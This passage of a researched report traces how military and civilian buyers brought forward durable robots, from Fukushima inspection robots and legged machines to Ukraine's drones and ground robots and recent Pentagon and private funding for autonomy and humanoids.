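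An operator who blogged as S.H. described the PackBots' limits. They could climb a few steps, but most of the stairs he saw were broken or twisted. The radio link was unreliable indoors, so the operators ran a cable to one robot and used it as a relay for the other. Dust made the floors so slippery that the robots needed a running start to get back up a slope on the way out. The robots' arms began to wear out within weeks, even without being overloaded. In the No. 2 building, steam fogged a PackBot's camera, according to Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear*.

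After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, Japan funded robots, built by three civilian organisations, to inspect and work inside damaged nuclear sites. *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system* (Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama, 2017) reports that by 2011 one organisation's robots were still in their containers, but there had been no money to maintain them and nobody knew how to operate them. The engineer who designed them had left the manufacturer, and some of the parts were no longer on sale. Even in working order, the robots would not have suited the conditions.

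A newer Japanese robot, Quince, arrived from two universities in June. S.H. thought it climbed stairs better than the PackBot, but he worried about dust and water getting into it. During an attempt to install a water gauge with Quince, the cable would not unroll properly. Workers from another company had already installed a gauge more quickly by hand.

The PackBot was in production, so its manufacturer had spare parts and could send an engineer to service it. Civilian research money had paid for Japan's emergency robots, but no customer had kept them in use. This is good evidence that procurement helps make robots reliable, though it does not show that the customer had to be an army. A nuclear industry that bought robots and practised with them every year might have made them just as reliable.

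### Walking machines that the Marines did not want

Wheels and tracks cannot reach much of the ground a soldier can cross, so DARPA paid for legs. Marc Raibert worked out a simple way to balance a running machine in the 1980s, partly with DARPA's money, and later founded the company Boston Dynamics. Let $v$ be the machine's forward speed, $v_d$ the speed its operator wants and $T$ the time each foot stays on the ground. The foot should land ahead of the hip by a distance

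$$x = \frac{vT}{2} + k(v - v_d),$$

where $k$ is a positive number that engineers tune. If a shove makes the machine go too fast, the second term puts the foot further forward, and the leg then slows the body down. The machine recovers its balance by taking a better next step, so it does not need an exact map of the ground.

Boston Dynamics built BigDog, a four-legged robot weighing about 109 kilograms, in 2005. A petrol engine powered its hydraulic legs. It could recover after slipping on ice or being kicked, and it once walked 10 kilometres in two and a half hours. DARPA then gave the company a \$32 million contract for a larger version, LS3, which was supposed to carry 180 kilograms for 32 kilometres without refuelling.

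Marines took LS3 on an exercise in Hawaii in 2014, and the Marine Corps put it into storage the following year. Its engine was loud enough to give away the Marines' position, and they did not know how they would repair it on patrol. The Marines also tried Spot, a smaller electric robot from the same company, which was quiet but could not carry enough.

Boston Dynamics survived because new owners funded it. Google bought the company in 2013, followed by the Japanese investor SoftBank and then the car maker Hyundai. In 2020 Boston Dynamics put its walking robot Spot on general sale for \$74,500. Factories, power companies and builders bought it to walk round their sites, read gauges and look for overheating machinery. By 2023 customers had more than a thousand Spots. DARPA had paid for the first robust walking on rough ground, but civilian buyers gave the company a reason to make a walking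 robot that could work every day.

### Honda's floors and ETH Zurich's mountain

Honda developed walking robots with its own money, without DARPA funding. It began research in 1986, revealed a humanoid that walked without a cable in 1996, and introduced the smaller ASIMO in 2000. Honda's engineers planned each movement so that the force under the robot's foot stayed within the edges of the sole, which kept the robot from tipping over. This worked well on floors and on stairs of known size. However, ASIMO never went into routine use outside demonstrations, and it did not help in the response to the Fukushima nuclear accident.

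For rough ground, the more important civilian advance came from neural networks that learn to walk in a computer simulation. In a method that researchers at ETH Zurich and Intel published in 2020, one network learns by trial and error, using exact data from the simulator on the shape and slipperiness of the ground. A second network then learns to copy the first using only what a real robot can sense from its joints and the movement of its body. Training on thousands of simulated surfaces often enables the robot to cross mud, snow or loose stones that the training did not include.

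In 2022 the Zurich group reported that its four-legged robot ANYmal had completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling. The robot now also used its cameras and laser scanners. It finished in 78 minutes, about the time signposted for people. Swiss and European public research funds, along with Intel, paid for most of this work.

Cheap walking robots came from China. The company Unitree, founded in 2016, sold its Go1 for \$2,700 in 2021, less than a twenty-fifth of the price of Spot, although Spot is a much tougher machine. By industry estimates, Unitree sold more than 20,000 four-legged robots in 2024. Cheap walking robots still had some connection to military research. Many small walking robots use powerful electric motors with very little gearing, which lets a leg give way slightly when it hits something. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to develop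 that design, partly with DARPA's support, and published plans that others could follow.

### An hour underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, brought military and civilian work together. Teams sent groups of robots into mines, an unfinished nuclear power station and finally a course built inside a cavern in Kentucky. The robots had to find objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated dummies, and report each object's position to within five metres. Only one person on each team could supervise the robots, and rock blocked most radio signals, so the robots had to explore largely by themselves.

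Eight teams reached the final with real robots, and each had an hour to find 40 objects. CERBERUS, an international team that included ETH Zurich, found 23. A team led by CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, also found 23. DARPA used their times to break the tie and gave CERBERUS the \$2 million first prize. The third team, MARBLE, found 18. No team found 60 percent of the objects, but the course combined darkness, dust, stairs and narrow passages, and people had almost no chance to rescue a stuck robot.

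In the 2020 round, two ANYmals used the learned walking controller for four one-hour missions, and it never caused a fall. Four hours is too short to show that failures are rare, but few walking robots had lasted that long in a place their engineers did not know.

The DARPA challenge strengthened several companies that sell mainly to civilians. Emesent, which spun out of CSIRO in 2018 and joined CSIRO's team, sells drone mapping equipment to mines. Ali Agha, who led the team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, later founded Field AI, which develops software for robots on building sites and in industry. The challenge also tested ANYmal robots under pressure, though their maker, ANYbotics, already existed when the challenge began.

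### Mines and milking sheds

Civilian customers have also paid for machines that survive dirt and heat. The mining company Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks in Western Australia worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than an ordinary truck. Part of the gain came from not stopping for driver breaks, so the figure measures use and is only weak evidence about breakdowns. The mine also builds and maintains the roads and controls who drives on them.

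Milking robots are an older example. Dutch farmers began using them in 1992. By the end of 2003, the year before the Pentagon asked for its first 162 robots for Iraq and Afghanistan, about 2,200 farms had at least one. They work most of the day and night among water, manure and kicking cows, but they stay in one place and the cows come to them.

Robots therefore did not need military buyers to become durable. But before about 2020, civilian buyers rarely paid for robots that could enter an unfamiliar building or cross rough ground, because few of them had work for robots there. Soldiers did have such work, and without a robot they had to send a person towards a bomb. The American military's purchases probably brought this kind of robustness forward by many years, which supports the weak claim. They may also explain why tough, remotely driven robots came into daily use on such ground so long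 before autonomous ones, although remote control was also much easier to achieve.

### Sponsors at the three stages

Militaries funded many of the first demonstrations on unprepared ground. The US Navy paid for early underwater recovery, the British Army for the Wheelbarrow, and DARPA for BigDog. Honda funded its humanoids' first steps on level floors, while civilian research funds supported most of the work on learned walking.

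The routine use of robots depended on buyers with a dangerous or dirty job to do. The British Army relied on bomb-disposal robots from the 1970s, and American forces used them on a far larger scale after 2002. Dairy farmers and mining companies paid to use robots routinely in places they had prepared themselves, and industrial firms did the same with walking robots from about 2020.

Between 2004 and 2008, the Pentagon paid for the first use of small tracked robots by the thousands. Farmers had already bought similar numbers of milking robots. Civilian buyers were the first to use four-legged robots in large numbers, and they mostly bought cheap Chinese models.

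## What has the war in Ukraine brought forward since 2022?

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, two large armies urgently needed robots, and at first they met much of that need with civilian machines. Ukrainian troops flew the Mavic, a camera drone that the Chinese company DJI sells to photographers and hobbyists. The troops nicknamed it the "iPhone of drones" because it steadies itself and automates much of the flying.

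They attacked with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters whose pilots steer by the picture from an onboard camera. Hobbyists had developed these for racing, and a small workshop could assemble one from off-the-shelf parts. In 2024 Ukrainian companies made about 2 million drones, more than 1.5 million of them FPVs, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

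Much of the software was civilian too. More than a decade before the invasion, hobbyists began writing ArduPilot, a free autopilot that can fly a drone along a list of map points. Ukrainian firms now build on it, and on free programs that recognise objects in pictures. Respeecher, a Ukrainian start-up that had worked on artificial voices for Hollywood, adapted its methods to pick out the sound of incoming drones and missiles. The listening stations that use its software cost about \$500 each.

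This is spin-on at a very large scale. Small drones were available in 2022 because consumer sales had already made their motors, cameras and batteries cheap. Military demand in this war explains only why Ukraine was making them by the million two years later.

The American drone maker Skydio built its X2 drone to requirements that the US military wrote in the early 2010s, with radios that stayed on fixed frequencies. Russian jamming cut the radio links, and the drone got a bad reputation among Ukrainian troops. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine. Their next model, the X10D, resists jamming and can navigate without satellites, although Skydio designed it mainly for companies and public-safety agencies. The X2 followed the military's written requirements and failed, which fits what Howell and colleagues found about narrow Air Force requests. Skydio told CSIS that it had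 warned about the fixed frequencies, which may be true, but the company has an interest in saying so.

### What jamming changed

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone uses to receive commands or satellite positions. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. Let $d_o$ be the distance from the drone to its operator and $d_j$ the distance to the jammer. If both transmit with equal power over open ground, the jamming reaches the drone more strongly than the operator's signal by a factor of

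$$\left(\frac{d_o}{d_j}\right)^2.$$

A drone 10 kilometres from its operator and 250 metres from a jammer receives the jamming 1,600 times more strongly than the operator's signal, if both transmit at the same power. A small jammer can therefore stop a drone that has flown safely for kilometres. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt wider areas. Ukraine's jammers often cut off its own drones.

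A drone without satellite positioning can estimate its movement by measuring how far features on the ground shift between successive camera images. Small errors add up, so if the estimate drifts by, for example, 2 percent of the distance flown, it will be 200 metres out after 10 kilometres. Software can correct the drift by matching the camera's view to stored satellite pictures. Skydio's drones could once navigate by camera only below 30 metres, because too few ground features are clear from higher up, but they can now do so at up to 300 metres.

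Engineers also made the control link harder to disrupt. Some machines use radios that switch automatically to a clear frequency. Others trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a cable limits a ground robot's range and that a blast or rough terrain can sever it.

The third response was software that keeps a drone on its target after the link is lost. The pilot selects the target on a screen, and the software tracks it through the camera and steers the drone the rest of the way. That last stretch is 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the CSIS study. One Ukrainian company sells a module that does this for \$50 to \$100. Unlike civilian drones, which normally land or fly home when they lose their link, these drones are built to carry on.

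CSIS reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a unit needs for each success falls from nearly seven to about 1.3.

These are the best published estimates, but they come from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, some of which make the software, and are not test results. Success means landing within what operators call a "reasonable radius", which may not be close enough to disable a tank. The best pilots succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so they have less to gain from it.

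The software was also rare at first. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, about 0.5%. Use has grown since. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that both armies now field drones that can lock on to a target and pursue it.

Two of the three dates for these abilities, first demonstration and even routine use, came decades before this war. The Maverick missile of 1972 could stay locked on a target that a pilot had picked on a television screen, and American Tomahawk cruise missiles were comparing the ground below with stored images in the 1980s. The war brought the third, volume use, at a price that cheap cameras and processors from consumer electronics had made possible.

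### The same answers on the Russian side

Russia developed similar abilities, though much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian sources. *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, reports that Russia first claimed in 2023 that its Lancet attack drone used AI, but finds no real confirmation beyond promotional videos and Russian media. *AI Arms Race*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a later Russian drone, the V2U, that uses a camera to navigate and identify targets. The V2U contains Chinese components and American processors.

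The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that both sides were using limited machine vision and target locking, not full autonomy. An independent assessment, CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, broadly agrees. It reports that the Russian military considers its computer vision fairly mature and its language software still experimental. Civilian engineers and volunteers wrote many of Russia's tools, as they did in Ukraine.

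Russia and Ukraine reached the same capabilities within a few years of each other, using parts from the same civilian suppliers, so cheap parts must explain much of this progress. But cheap parts alone would not have made resistance to jamming so urgent, because before 2022 few civilian customers expected anyone to jam their drones on purpose.

### A supply service run by robots

Ground robots took longer to spread. Most are low platforms on wheels or tracks that carry supplies, wounded soldiers, mines or a gun. Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 of them to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to *Networked for War*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) reports orders for 25,000 more in the first half of 2026 and a goal of 50,000 for the year.

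The Ukrainian defence ministry publishes monthly mission figures. The table combines the figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* with the latest count in its *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

| Month in 2026 | Ground robot missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| March | 9,072 |
| May | 14,059 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| November | 31,769 |

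Robots in Ukraine carried out 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November. Varian counted just over 25,000 missions by American bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan in all of 2007, and Ukraine reported as many in August alone. Monthly growth slowed from about 19 percent between January and August to about 8 percent between August and November.

All these figures come from one side in the war. Units log each mission in DELTA, the army's digital map and command system, and staff at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check the entries. The checks make the figures more reliable than a press release, but Brave1 also promotes the robots. The records are part of ePoints, a scheme that rewards units with credit for new equipment, so some of the growth may reflect more complete reporting. The trend itself is hard to doubt, because deliveries have also risen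 and independent accounts describe the same growth.

The Third Assault Brigade is one of the heaviest users of ground robots. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of the brigade's ground robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. Its robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. At 200 kilograms per trip, roughly the most that Modern War Institute gives for one of the brigade's missions, 300 tons would take about 1,500 trips, or a fifth of all the missions the ministry counted nationwide that month. Either the robots were heavily concentrated in a few brigades or one of the figures is wrong.

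Ukraine's use of ground robots is quite likely concentrated in a minority of its brigades. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that the number of units using ground robots doubled between January and June 2026, but quotes a specialist who said that most brigades still had no working robot unit of their own.

The number of Russian ground robots is much less certain. Ukraine claimed in November 2026 to have hit more than 4,000 of them that year, but Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally of Russian losses since 2022 was 3,213. A hit robot may survive, and the two counts may use different rules, but neither reliably shows how many robots Russia has. Russia's best-known model is the Kurier, a small tracked vehicle. *Kurier UGV* (2026), by the pro-Ukrainian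 investigators InformNapalm, traces Chinese electronics and batteries to its developers.

### Seven robots for one soldier

In November 2025 Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion reported that it had rescued a soldier stranded for 33 days with a badly injured leg. It succeeded on the seventh attempt, after losing six robots in the earlier attempts, four of which belonged to neighbouring units, according to Haladei (2025), in *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike*.

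The seventh robot, a Maul, carries one person in an armoured capsule on top. A mine blew off one of its wheels about halfway to the soldier, but its operators could still control it, according to Soldier Magazine's *Robot rescue*. The soldier climbed into the capsule, and the robot brought him back under drone attack. The whole trip took about six hours. Soldier Magazine puts him about 30 kilometres behind Russian lines. Modern War Institute places him 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, but that was the length of the whole route.

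The published accounts are based on the battalion's own report and video. But *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026), from the Ukrainian army's news agency ArmyInform, describes another evacuation that failed repeatedly, ten times in all, before it succeeded.

Ordinary missions are dangerous too. Mines, drones, gunfire and difficult terrain frequently destroy the robots, as Bidochko notes. Suppose, for illustration, that each robot has only a one-in-five chance of getting through and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of seven succeeds is then

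$$1 - 0.8^7 \approx 0.79.$$

An army can therefore get fairly dependable results from very undependable machines, as long as it can accept losing them. The mission figures also suggest that the robots have short working lives. If Ukraine received all 50,000 robots it planned for 2026, each would have averaged only about four of the missions logged by the end of November. If it received half, the average would be about eight. Some robots were surely in storage or doing work the ministry did not count, so these averages are only a rough guide.

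This differs from the reliability the US Army wanted from its small robots, which was to run for many hours between failures. Ukrainian robots also have to cope with mud, snow and broken roads, but enemy drones often destroy them before they wear out, so their makers have less reason to build motors that last for years.

### Who is driving?

The mission totals count trips, whether or not a person steered. They are evidence of volume use, and say nothing about autonomy.

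People still steer most of the robots. RAND judged in April 2026 that ground robots were "mostly still remotely operated", with autonomous functions largely confined to specific tasks. A year earlier, CSIS had found that Ukrainian companies had not yet tackled autonomous navigation on the ground. A person controlled the Maul that rescued the soldier, and an operator uses a tablet to control the armed robot that Griessel describes as Ukraine's most decorated.

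In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of remotely operated ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots towards Russian lines near Lyman, and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). The number appears to come from Russian sources, which Defense Express relays in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*.

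Russian forces lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service they had used to control ground robots. Soldiers then began walking beside many of the robots to operate them, according to a Ukrainian commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*. That put the soldiers back in the danger the robots were supposed to spare them. Robots that could find their own way would have needed the link much less.

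Remote driving is also hard work. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute article, drove a TALON robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He once spent almost forty minutes inching it down a shallow ravine because none of its four cameras showed the ground just in front of its tracks. Ukrainian drivers face the same problem, often with poor video over a slow satellite link. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away, averaging 2 kilometres per hour over the round trip. A drone hit the robot on the journey, and its operators briefly lost contact with it.

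Demand for ground autonomy is strong, and the first results have appeared. In November 2026 a Ukrainian National Guard unit reported that its robot had covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. The troops had first scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional map, according to Mukhina (2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The crew could then watch for mines and Russian drones while the robot drove.

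The technology behind the Ukrainian trip was not new, though the trip is impressive for a cheap robot near the front. Waymo's taxis had relied on detailed maps for years, and DARPA's RACER vehicles had already driven off-road without them. After shelling, a road may no longer match a map made the week before.

Aerial drones got these functions before ground robots did, although both armies needed them in both kinds of machine. Military demand does not explain that difference very well. The technical explanation fits better, because the problem is easier in the air. A drone in open air has little to bump into and can often fly straight at its target, while a ground robot has to navigate mud, craters and debris along the way.

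### Why the war sped up some abilities

In Ukraine, feedback reaches engineers quickly. Brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone battalions that repair robots within hours and change the robots' radios or software when Russian jamming changes. American soldiers in Iraq waited much longer for their reports to lead to changes in their robots. When a new type of drone appears, the team behind Ukraine's listening stations needs about a week to record enough of its sound for retraining the software, and then updates every station remotely.

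Many small firms can also try different designs at once. Griessel counts about 550 models of ground robot from 270 Ukrainian makers. But military units struggle to repair so many different models. A Ukrainian officer complained of "different parts, different nuts and bolts, different motors".

Armies at war also accept losses that would ruin a civilian business. A soldier quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* calls the robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". The alternative is to send people, and some Ukrainian soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions under the threat of drones. Even a robot that arrived only one time in five could be worth using in those conditions, although it would be too unreliable for a hospital or a parcel company.

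The most common tasks are also simple. A supply robot carries a box from one place to another, and a person loads and unloads it. Simple tasks let a crude machine become useful early, and its makers learn what to fix from the missions it completes.

These conditions may not exist elsewhere. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that NATO armies should not assume that methods suited to Ukraine's defensive front would suit their own plans. The same caution applies to the robots, since a machine that makes sense on a front full of drones, a few kilometres from its workshop, might be a poor buy for an army that fights far from home.

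### Work that still needs hands

The war has done very little to advance robot dexterity. When a task seems to need hands, Ukrainian engineers have usually found a way to do it without them. *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a six-wheeled robot that lays wire barriers by letting the wire unspool behind it. A \$20,000 mine-clearing robot covers 7,000 square metres a day at walking pace. Both robots do valuable work without having to pick up unfamiliar objects.

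People still do other jobs. RAND expects ground robots to matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future, not as replacements for infantry, and Frontliner's *AI soldier* finds that humanoid robots cannot yet replace soldiers in combat positions. Even in the seven-robot rescue, the wounded man had to get into the Maul's capsule himself. If he had been unconscious, the robot could have reached him but could not have lifted him in.

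Neither army has a robot that can lift and treat casualties, even though one would save lives on both sides of the front. The same need led the US Army and DARPA to fund work on remote surgery in the 1990s. During the war, the largest advances in robot hands came from companies such as Google and Physical Intelligence, which were working on kitchen and tabletop tasks. Because their needs were urgent, the armies bought technology that was nearly ready, which dexterous robots were not.

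## Who pays for robots now, and for which abilities?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for about \$75 billion for drones and defences against them. Nearly all the robots it wants to buy are built to fly, sail or drive. Private investors pay for most of the work on robots that handle objects, and Chinese companies build most of the world's humanoids.

Budget figures need care because the Pentagon must go through several steps before it can spend money. It first sends Congress a request, which is the figure headlines tend to report. Congress then authorises programmes in one law and appropriates money for them in another. The Pentagon can obligate the money only after that, usually by signing a contract.

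### The first separate budget for autonomy

For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon requested \$13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had listed them as their own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes \$13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. About 70 percent, or \$9.4 billion, was for aircraft, \$1.7 billion was for surface vessels, \$734 million was for underwater craft, and \$210 million, less than 2 percent, was for ground robots. A separate item of \$1.2 billion was mainly for software that helps different machines work together.

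The category is much broader than autonomy in the sense used here, because it includes remotely operated machines. A drone that a pilot flies by satellite counts in the same way as one that finds its own route. The money was also spread across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). Congress never voted on the \$13.4 billion as a single item, so it is hard to say how much of it the Pentagon received.

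Some of the request also depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The Air Force requested \$789.4 million for prototypes of drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Without reconciliation, the figure would have been \$111 million, according to Defense One (2025).

The Pentagon is buying at both ends of the price range. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the forces to treat small drones as "consumable", more like ammunition than aircraft. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a purchasing plan that offers manufacturers \$1 billion over two years for more than 300,000 small attack drones, or at most about \$3,300 each. At the expensive end, the 2027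 budget request includes \$427 million to buy three medium-sized uncrewed ships and test their equipment, or about \$140 million per ship.

### From Replicator to a \$54.6 billion request

The Pentagon announced an earlier plan for cheap drones, Replicator, in 2023. It wanted to field thousands of them quickly to counter China, and requested \$500 million for this in fiscal year 2025. But by 2025 the programme was struggling. Defense One's *The Pentagon's \$54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) blames criticism in Congress over slow progress, unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent home within the Pentagon.

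The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) then absorbed Replicator. DAWG received \$225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon requested \$54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail \$55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Only \$1 billion of the request was in the base budget, which Congress debates every year. The other \$53.6 billion depended on a new reconciliation bill.

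The comparison with 2026 exaggerates the increase, because an official told Task & Purpose that DAWG, which was set up in 2025, could spend the money over as many as five years. Spread evenly over five years, \$53.6 billion would be about \$10.7 billion a year, still 47 times the 2026 figure.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the \$53.6 billion into five parts.

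| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed machines and encouraging industry to make more | \$16.85 billion | 31% |
| Defences against enemy drones | \$14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying the machines during a war | \$13.53 billion | 25% |
| Software and testing for machines that work together | \$4.5 billion | 8% |
| Training people and running exercises | \$4.32 billion | 8% |

Only the \$4.5 billion for software and testing is clearly for developing autonomy. It would pay for ways to give a group of machines a goal and let them work out how to achieve it. Even this small share is slightly more than DARPA's whole 2026 budget. The supply money would pay for items such as leased sites and thousands of container platforms, which an army needs however autonomous its drones are.

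The budget accounts also don't clearly separate research from procurement. The Pentagon requested all of DAWG's money as research funding, even though the largest share would buy machines. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney defended this choice in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. He said drones now change within weeks, so the forces would buy small batches and keep improving them instead of settling on one design. A large "research" budget is therefore weak evidence of large-scale research.

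### Air, sea and ground in 2027

The overview does not break down the \$16.85 billion by aircraft, ships and ground robots. The Pentagon's ordinary programmes, which are separate from DAWG, are easier to compare. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists five programmes or groups of programmes for uncrewed aircraft, for which the Pentagon requested about \$5.8 billion. The largest request, \$2.58 billion, is for drones that accompany fighters. The Pentagon requested about \$1 billion for uncrewed ships and underwater vehicles combined.

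The list has no separate entry for uncrewed ground vehicles. It covers only selected weapons, so smaller ground robots may be in other parts of the budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to add roughly \$20 million to the Army's new XM30 armoured vehicle program to develop uncrewed ground vehicles.

Aircraft therefore dominate the requests for both years. Autonomous functions also appeared first in the air in Ukraine, but the American requests came later, so they do not explain that order. Pentagon planners had seen which machines worked and asked for more of them.

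### What Congress has approved so far

Congress has not approved the \$53.6 billion. By early September 2026, the House had passed its defence authorisation bill, and committees in both chambers had finished their own versions. According to the Congressional Research Service, each version gave DAWG the \$1 billion in the base request, as did the House Appropriations Committee's spending bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to restrict DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon delivered some overdue reports.

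In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a compromise bill that would move nearly \$69 billion of the Pentagon's one-time requests into the regular budget. The committee's *Defense, 2027* gives \$6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional \$3 billion for DAWG. If the \$3 billion comes on top of the original \$1 billion, DAWG would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon requested. The committee would also spread the new money across the Army, Navy and Air Force, so DAWG might not control all of it.

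The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives two reasons for objecting to one-time funding. The first is that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation law's defence money almost a year after Congress passed it. The second is that companies will build factories only if they can expect orders every year. Belenzon and Cioaca's work on guaranteed demand supports the second argument, since a manufacturer that expects a single round of orders has less reason to invest.

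The government is still running on a stopgap funding law that lasts until 11 December 2026, and Congress had not finished the annual spending bills at the end of November, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March. These laws normally hold spending at the previous year's level, so unless Congress makes an exception, DAWG will continue at about \$226 million a year, 0.4 percent of the request.

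The Pentagon is also setting up a command that could give drone makers the steady buyer that Replicator never became. In September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the forces' separate drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. Congress must still approve it, although according to the memo the defence secretary could delegate some powers without a new law.

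### Small change for humanoids

The known American military contracts for humanoids are tiny by comparison. The Army's xTechHumanoid competition offers prizes and a pool of up to \$1.25 million for follow-on work. The Air Force has reportedly awarded about \$2 million to adapt Digit, a humanoid that Agility Robotics developed for warehouses. Foundation, a start-up that builds humanoids for soldiers as well as factories, reportedly has \$24 million in government contracts.

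These sums come to about \$27 million, which would buy roughly 8,000 small attack drones at \$3,300 each. The total leaves out secret work and the grants that military research offices make to universities for robot hands. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than 1 percent of the request for DAWG.

Digit is an example of spin-on. Agility designed it to move plastic boxes for civilian customers, and the Air Force is paying to test whether it can do similar work on a base. Foundation, by contrast, has sought military customers from the start. But \$24 million in contracts would not pay for developing a dexterous humanoid, so the company also needs private investors.

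### What private investors are betting on

Private investors have put far more into general-purpose robots. In September 2025 the American humanoid company Figure announced it had raised more than \$1 billion. Physical Intelligence, whose models have enabled robots to tidy unfamiliar homes, raised \$600 million that November. Skild AI, which develops software to control many types of robot, raised about \$1.4 billion in January 2026. Together the three raised about \$3 billion in five months, roughly 110 times the known military funding for humanoids.

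The comparison is inexact, but the imbalance is too large for adjustments to reverse. The companies will spend their money over several years, and some of it will go on factories, computers and walking. Investors are also betting on future sales, so a large investment does not show that a robot can already do useful work.

Civilian funding also exceeds military funding for autonomous ground vehicles. Waymo raised \$16 billion in February 2026, about 76 times the Pentagon's 2026 request for ground robots. The Marine Corps' first production contract for autonomous vehicles was worth nearly \$20 million. The Pentagon is the larger funder in places where few civilian customers need robots, such as the open sea and defended airspace.

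### How many humanoids, and who has them?

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies have sold. The market research firm IDC estimates that makers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three other estimates for the same six months: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone from a Chinese industry alliance. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000.

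Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. Unitree's announced total of about 18,000 humanoids built excludes wheeled models, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), but other counts may include them. The industry bodies also have an interest in a high number. Counterpoint's later figures, in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), add more than 16,000 robots from July to September, bringing the year's total past 38,000.

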